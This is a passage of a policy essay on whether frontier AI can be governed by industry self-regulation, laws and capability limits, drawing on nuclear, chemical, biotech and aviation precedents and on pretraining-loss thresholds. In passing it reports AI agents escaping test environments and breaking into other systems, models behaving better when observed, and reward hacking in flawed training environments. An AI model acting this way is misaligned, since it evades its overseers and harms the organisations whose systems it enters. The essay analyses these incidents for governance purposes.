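Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, started out dirtier than comparable firms, and in King and Lenox's main analysis they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it helped its members improve. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade studied, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress without having caused it.

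King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A polluting firm could join for the reputation and then do little. The association could expel members but never had, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chemical Processing reports that the association later required outside audits. This at least addressed the problem of members assessing themselves.

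### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

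The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned many of these principles into guidelines, issued in June 1976 on the same day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. It was slow to revise them at first because the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for doing so, but the episode probably delayed research by no more than two or three years.

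*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) presents the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. It is good evidence that they can keep to a short pause, but this one lasted only seven months, and the rules that followed came from a government agency that could withdraw a laboratory's funding. Few people were making money from the technique at the time. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Genentech, the first big company to use it, was not founded until 1976.

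### Aircraft

The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking of a new airliner on its behalf, under a programme that Congress mandated. US regulators have delegated such work for more than half a century, because manufacturers have most of the expertise. The safety record was excellent for a long time. Between early 2009 and April 2018, no passenger on a large US carrier died in an accident, although pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also deserve credit for that.

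Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and that relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee also found that in 2016 a Boeing employee doing certification work had raised concerns inside the company that never reached the FAA.

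Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules, in which case the rules were inadequate. But an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* quotes the committee's warning that radical changes could jeopardise "the remarkable level of safety" of recent decades. In December 2020, Congress passed a bipartisan law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over those employees.

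### What made self-regulation last

Five conditions account for most of the difference between these cases.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Genetic engineering | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few participants | 26 US utilities in 2015 | 160 members among about 1,500 firms | A small research field | Two main makers of large airliners |
| One accident hurts all | Yes | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through threatened bans | Partly; Boeing bore most of the cost |
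| Participants know how the others behave | Inspections by peers | Self-assessment only, at first | Mostly open research | Secrets stayed inside Boeing |
| Power to punish | Grades, insurance, disclosure to the regulator | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | Loss of grants | Refusal of a certificate |
| A state ready to step in | Yes | Yes on pollution, but not to enforce the code | Yes | Yes, but with weak oversight |

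Frontier AI meets the first condition for now, since September's White House accord needed only five developers and one chipmaker to sign. However, no Chinese company signed it, and unlike AI developers, US nuclear utilities never had to worry about losing customers to foreign competitors.

The second condition is weaker. AI companies do share a political risk. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, describes the movement against data centres as an outlet for all the public's anxieties about AI, and urges the companies to cooperate before governments act. But a company can also gain from a rival's accident, because business customers can often switch to another model within days. Ellis says other industries find INPO hard to copy partly because regional utilities don't compete with each other.

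He also cites the absence of trade secrets. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn ideas worth a great deal of money. AI companies therefore need outside evaluators to do the inspections that INPO assigns to peers. Sharing reports of mishaps would be easier, since a developer can explain how an agent escaped from its test environment without revealing how it trained the model.

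Self-regulation in AI largely lacks punishment. No industry body can grade a frontier developer, raise its insurance premium or expel it from anything it needs. Competition law is an obstacle, as King and Lenox found for chemicals, because rivals who jointly penalise a company may be breaking the law. In February 2026 the US antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, replied that such collaboration can be good for competition, especially in AI. If the final guidance protects joint safety standards, developers will no longer have competition law as an excuse for not enforcing them. An insurer owned by the developers, like the one the utilities own, would also give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

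The last condition may matter most. Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. No US agency has comparable power over frontier AI, and the president has said the companies should police themselves.

The oil industry shows how easily a copy of INPO can lose these features. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, staff of the presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. According to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010), they wanted it to be able to impose sanctions, to be independent of lobbying groups such as the American Petroleum Institute, and to operate alongside a strong federal regulator. The next year, the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

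### Whether self-regulation pays

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks AI companies have a selfish reason to regulate themselves better. In *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), which includes a case study of frontier AI, he argues that credible self-regulation can be "economically rational rather than merely aspirational" because it reduces the threat of outside regulation. His proposed system includes transparent procedures, due process for members and carefully limited information sharing. Government would support it by linking its purchases to the industry's benchmarks. Congress could later write the rules into law and use them to override conflicting state laws.

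The argument holds for the industry as a whole but less well for each company. Suppose five developers would each lose $40 billion if an accident at any one of them led to harsh new laws. One developer can cut the chance of such an accident by one percentage point by spending $1 billion. That precaution is worth buying for the group, because it saves the five of them $2 billion in expected losses. But the developer's own share of the saving is only $400 million, so it does better by skipping the precaution and hoping the others are careful. It would take the precaution if skipping it were sure to bring a penalty of more than $600 million. If 100 companies shared the same total loss, each one's share of the saving would be only $20 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $980 million.

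Government contracts could supply part of that penalty, since a company that failed the benchmarks would lose sales. This is the most promising part of Gavoor's plan, provided the government is willing to turn away a supplier it depends on.

If good behaviour removes the threat of regulation, companies lose their reason to keep behaving well. In nuclear power the threat remained, because the NRC continued its own inspections after INPO began. City Journal's preferred model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, also relies on government. It is a private body, but US law requires most brokers to join it, it can fine or ban them, and a federal agency supervises it. An equivalent for AI would be a serious regime, but Congress would have to create much of it.

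### Stable technology and survivable accidents

Even an AI version of INPO that met all five conditions would face two difficulties that the utilities didn't. The first is the speed of change. Ellis describes US nuclear plants' technology as essentially identical, so a lesson learned at one plant could protect the others for decades. A frontier developer may train several new generations of models between two INPO-style inspections. Embedded evaluators would shorten the gap, but their standards would still have to keep up with new capabilities. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, yet one new piece of software was enough to defeat the checks.

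The other difficulty is that these industries learned largely from accidents they could survive. In the mid-1980s a series of equipment failures disabled a cooling system at Davis-Besse, the plant that later had the corroded lid. The NRC had inspected the plant less than a year earlier but had concentrated on how well managers controlled it. After the failures, the NRC began examining individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing. Reviewers of AI companies could easily make the same mistake, since the White House accord is mostly about internal controls and who reports to whom.

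Self-regulation was easier for biologists because they could collect reassuring evidence in small, contained experiments. An AI model, unlike bacteria, might behave better when it detects that it is being observed, which would make such evidence less reliable. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody can recall an AI model that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

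The Three Mile Island accident killed no one at the time, but it frightened utilities into founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). AI companies can't count on their first major accident being so mild. They could learn from smaller accidents, such as the escape at OpenAI in September, if they treated each one as a shared crisis. So far the response has been new controls inside OpenAI and an accord with no penalties.

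## Whether AI laws survive political pressure and keep up with the technology

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has lasted partly because a regulator with legal powers backs it. AI companies would need similar backing, so it matters whether AI laws can last. Laws seem more durable than company promises, since a legislature usually needs months to change a statute. But laws also weaken over time, and scholars have described several ways this happens.

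### How rules decay and how they take root

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them. One of his examples was the truck weight limits that US states set in the early 1930s. Legislators could defend low limits as protection for the roads, but low limits also protected railways from competition. Stigler found that limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

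Capture of this kind is easier when a few companies bear the costs of a rule and millions of people share the benefits. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 100 million people by $100 each. The benefits would total $10 billion, twice the costs. But each company would be willing to spend millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would spend a week of evenings defending it for $100.

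Rules also become outdated because technology changes faster than the law, which scholars call the pacing problem. (Amodei uses "pacing" differently, to mean a deliberate slowdown.) A 1986 US law let police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, and Congress assumed that anyone who left a message on a server that long had abandoned it. Free webmail made that assumption plainly wrong. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, but a decade later Congress still hadn't repealed the 180-day rule.

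The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms once the public stops paying attention. In 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks and cut the top rate of income tax to 28%. No particular group had a reason to defend this bargain. By 1993 Congress had raised the top rate to 39.6%, and it kept adding new tax breaks.

Patashnik also found reforms that lasted because they created groups with a stake in defending them. Until 1978, a federal board decided where US airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress ended those controls and later closed the board. New airlines entered the market, old ones rebuilt their networks around hubs, and passengers got used to lower fares. Deregulation survived a long series of airline bankruptcies because so many people would have lost if the controls had returned.

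### The European Union

The EU's AI Act took a long time to cover frontier models. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots use. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes it poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

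The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal information requests, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

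The first serious case concerns the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems this year. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open this month. "Fully enforced" was therefore an exaggeration in September, but the AI Office has moved reasonably fast for a body that gained its powers four months ago.

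The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape during testing, and lawyers disagree about the Act's reach (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests of hacking ability (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026), so they could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The Commission could reply that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including its development. That reply is stronger if the escaped model was a version of one already on the market.

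This is a clear case of the pacing problem, because legislators had products in mind and the most alarming failures of 2026 happened before there was a product.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed part of the Act. The rules on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for general-purpose model duties did not change.

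The official reason is that the technical standards weren't ready and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules. This is true but incomplete. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. But industry contributed to the delay, since companies supply many of the experts who write the standards. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory classed more than half of the main committee's members as representatives of companies or consultancies. The delay suited their employers, even if none of them obstructed the work.

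Critics disagree about how much the omnibus changed. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. This is mildly encouraging for those who want the rules to last, since the obligations remain, but legislators could postpone deadlines again.

The omnibus also made the law stricter in places. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. It also gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. For those systems, the office can inspect premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and charge an offender for the investigation. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of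 a company's average daily income until the company complies. Norland, the imaginary developer with revenue of $3 billion, would owe up to about $410,000 a day. After about seven months, the total would exceed the largest ordinary fine, which is 3% of a year's turnover.

These powers are weaker over the models themselves, because the leading developers train them mostly in the United States, where EU inspectors can't enter buildings. Uuk describes an open letter in which several safety groups also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

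### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required much more than disclosure. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, undergo yearly outside audits, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for later violations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

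A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model or require audits. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

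SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's published framework, but the company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force, and SB 53 did not forbid this.

The first public dispute under the law came that same month, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If companies can defend themselves by citing ambiguities in their own frameworks, the state attorney general, who alone can seek the fines, will have a hard time proving violations.

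New York softened its law in the same way, but within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York's law is still stricter than California's in that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them and can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

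| Measure | Training compute that triggers it | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10²⁵ operations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026; formal investigations may open soon |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
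| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, final | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | None of its own | Revoked in January 2025 |

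Norland would face a maximum fine of $90 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A company of that size would lose more than $1 million if it delayed a release by a day.

### The federal government and preemption

Biden's 2023 order required developers above the threshold to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order, then fifteen months old, before the department had finished the rule, so there was no established reporting routine for anyone to defend. One part that did survive, under a new name, was the government's AI testing institute, which companies had found useful.

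Agencies could try to regulate AI under old statutes instead. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, for instance, rests on wording from 1938. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) explains why relying on old statutes has become harder. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. One court, for example, let the Energy Department count three-horsepower motors as "small electric motors". The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, and judges now look for the best reading themselves. LawAI suggests that Congress explicitly authorize an agency to define a term such as "frontier model", so that the agency could update the definition without waiting for a new statute.

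Congress has spent more effort on preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from making their own rules. In 2025 Republicans tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules, and the Senate rejected the freeze 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so California's and New York's AI laws remained.

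The 2026 proposals to override state AI laws offer the states federal rules for AI developers in return. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, unions and consumer groups objected, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft, which would give AI companies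 a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

Much of the argument is about whether federal law should be a minimum, which states may exceed, or a maximum, which they may not. Supporters of a maximum point out that developers train one model for the whole country. They argue that fifty sets of rules would cost a lot to follow, and that a large state such as California could end up regulating everyone. This complaint is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier safety, where New York rewrote its law to match California's.

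In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models, although he would accept federal preemption of state laws on matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

The case for a federal minimum looks even stronger when the rules have to last for decades. A federal law with a 5% yearly risk of failing has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, as the earlier table shows. If a state law with the same risk stands behind it, and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts 20 years is 59%. The true benefit is smaller because the same companies would lobby against both laws, so their failures wouldn't be independent. A federal maximum provides no such benefit, since a future president could stop enforcing the federal law while it still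 blocked state laws.

Even so, states might do well to accept a federal maximum in exchange for a real power to block dangerous models, because neither California nor New York has that power. Congress could reduce the risk by suspending state laws only while the federal agency is funded and publishing reviews.

### Money and voters

AI companies spend heavily to influence regulation. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimate that the digital industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Election money has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million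 in 2025. The fund supports light national rules in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

The industry is not united, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. This is consistent with Stigler's theory, because companies can also seek rules that burden their rivals. It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic is protecting the public or its own market position, and it is probably doing some of both.

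In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. Opinions given in polls often don't affect how people vote, so the elections of November 2026 are better evidence. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

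Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, so these votes are weak evidence of how people view superintelligence. They fit Stigler's reasoning fairly well, because a data centre's harms fall on one town, whose residents know each other and can organise, whereas everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe and nobody in particular feels responsible for preventing it. Supporters of frontier AI rules might gain some support from these local campaigns, but a company can satisfy a town by paying for its own power station, which doesn't make its models safer.

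The same elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that, according to voter surveys, AI and data centres were part of the reason. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare article, more cautiously notes that AI was rarely the headline issue. It says the new Congress will probably leave the patchwork of state laws in place but might pass a federal standard and toughen oversight. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

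### Which provisions lasted

The US record fits CSIS's finding that the measures closest to industry practice become law. Duties to publish, report and protect whistleblowers survived, while legislators or governors removed bans on releasing dangerous models, compulsory audits and fines that grew with the size of the project. Regulatory capture largely explains this pattern, since the surviving duties put little burden on the leading developers. But Governor Newsom's worry about smaller models was a reasonable objection, and even if he was wrong about the bill, he may not have been serving the industry.

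Europe looks like an exception, because its large fines and its power to order a model off the market both survived. Stigler's theory may explain that too. The companies that would pay the fines are mostly American, while the rules that the EU postponed would have applied to thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, which have influence with national governments. When the frontier rules threatened European developers in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct.

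Falling behind the technology has done more damage to AI laws than repeal. More than five and a half years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first likely investigation of a frontier developer, and that investigation may fail because of a gap in the law's scope. Newer laws have some protection against becoming outdated. The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. These measures would not keep up with a field that produces a new generation of models every few months unless the regulator is also allowed to act on dangers that the definitions missed.

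It is too early to tell whether these laws will weaken once public attention fades. SB 53 is less than a year old, and this year's escapes and break-ins have kept AI in the news. The laws will be harder to defend after several years without a dramatic incident, because legislators could then argue that the rules are unnecessary, even if the rules are what prevented one.

By then the laws may have defenders. Mätzler's firm acts as the local representative that the EU requires many foreign developers to appoint, so it would lose business if the Act disappeared. Evaluators, auditors and the specialists who write safety reports are in a similar position. But they benefit from testing and paperwork, not necessarily from holding AI back. A limit on capabilities would need other supporters, such as makers of specialised tools that would lose their market to a more general model, or insurers that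 would have to pay for its accidents. Every developer waiting to sell a forbidden model would oppose the limit, and the more valuable the model looked, the more they could spend to have the limit lifted.

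## Whether a capability limit can be measured and stay meaningful

A law that forbids AI above a certain level has to define that level in terms inspectors and courts can apply. The definition has to track danger, and keep tracking it once companies have a financial reason to score low. Most proposals rely on training compute, how well a model predicts text, or how it performs in tests.

### Why compute limits weaken

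Training compute is easy to calculate and check, and it used to be a reasonable guide to capability. With a fixed training method, models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute.

The link between training compute and capability is now much weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 although OpenAI used less compute to train it. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed on 4 December that most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of them advanced the frontier. California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the level meant to cover them.

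Better training methods explain much of this, and they weaken any fixed compute cap. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained within the cap four years from now would take 3⁴ = 81 times as much compute to train with today's methods. Genewein and colleagues cite the newest published estimate, a sixfold gain each year, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 times.

Other evidence suggests slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.88-fold a year. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and larger runs may benefit more.

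The table applies all three rates to a cap of 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed today to match a capped model four years from now | Cap needed in four years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1.88-fold (Patel and Han) | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold (illustration) | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold (newest estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 7.7 × 10²² |

A regulator could lower the cap each year, but it would have to know how fast, and after four years the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred. If the sixfold estimate is right, the regulator would end up policing training runs that sixteen H100 chips could finish in about two months. Patel and Han's result also suggests that restrictions on algorithm research, like those in the MIRI draft treaty, would miss most of the gains unless they covered training data too.

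But Kaplan stressed that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. That is a reason to limit the total compute a company uses for research, as Lifland and his colleagues prefer, instead of the amount that goes into one model.

### Loss as a limit

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

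L = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published its own loss figures on 22 November. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

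In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that all developers should use this measure and build shared safety standards on it. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not say where the first limit should sit or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Brockman took up the measure in their wider proposal eight days later.

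A limit on loss avoids the main weakness of a limit on compute, because a developer that finds a better algorithm will reach the loss limit with fewer operations but still has to stop there. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Loss also takes little compute to calculate, and it has stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete.

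Nobody can tell in advance from a model's loss how dangerous it will be. OpenAI could report afterwards that mathematical discoveries began near 0.76, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator would have to guess the loss at which a model could escape its developer's control, and leave a wide margin.

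The margin between the best model and a limit can also disappear quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a regulator had set a loss limit of 0.70 when the best model stood at 0.76, developers would have needed 2.7 years to reach it at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

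The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of improvements at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which he found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. One company catching up after its own delays is weak evidence of a lasting trend, but it would still have taken OpenAI past most limits that looked comfortably distant a year ago.

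Broader capability scores didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article, describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December, which METR calls a hypothesis. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Whatever the cause, loss and capability can evidently change at very different rates.

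### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table combines figures from his post, as reported by 凤凰网, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

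| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Epoch AI's public index gives the four models scores of about 129, 143, 147 and 138, so the pattern doesn't depend on a private Anthropic measure.

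Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, because loss rises sharply when a model gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Inspectors could probably catch crude tricks by training the model a little more on ordinary text before measuring its loss. Subtler tricks would be harder to find, and embedded evaluators who had watched the training run would have the best chance.

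Scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own unpublished code, so a score of 0.76 at one company means something different at the other. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, though researchers can correct for that. An outside body could hold a common test text, but it would have to replace the text regularly, because parts of it would leak into training data and make later models look better than they were.

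Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". If the program that scores a model's work has a loophole, training can teach the model to exploit it instead of doing the task. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

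This is a strong argument against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki wanted "other measurements" as well, so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Both also have commercial interests, since a limit on pretraining would most hurt the company furthest ahead in it.

Ivanov has estimated how fast models would keep improving under a limit on loss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. A limit on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the plausible range for the remaining speed is from about a third to three quarters of the original.

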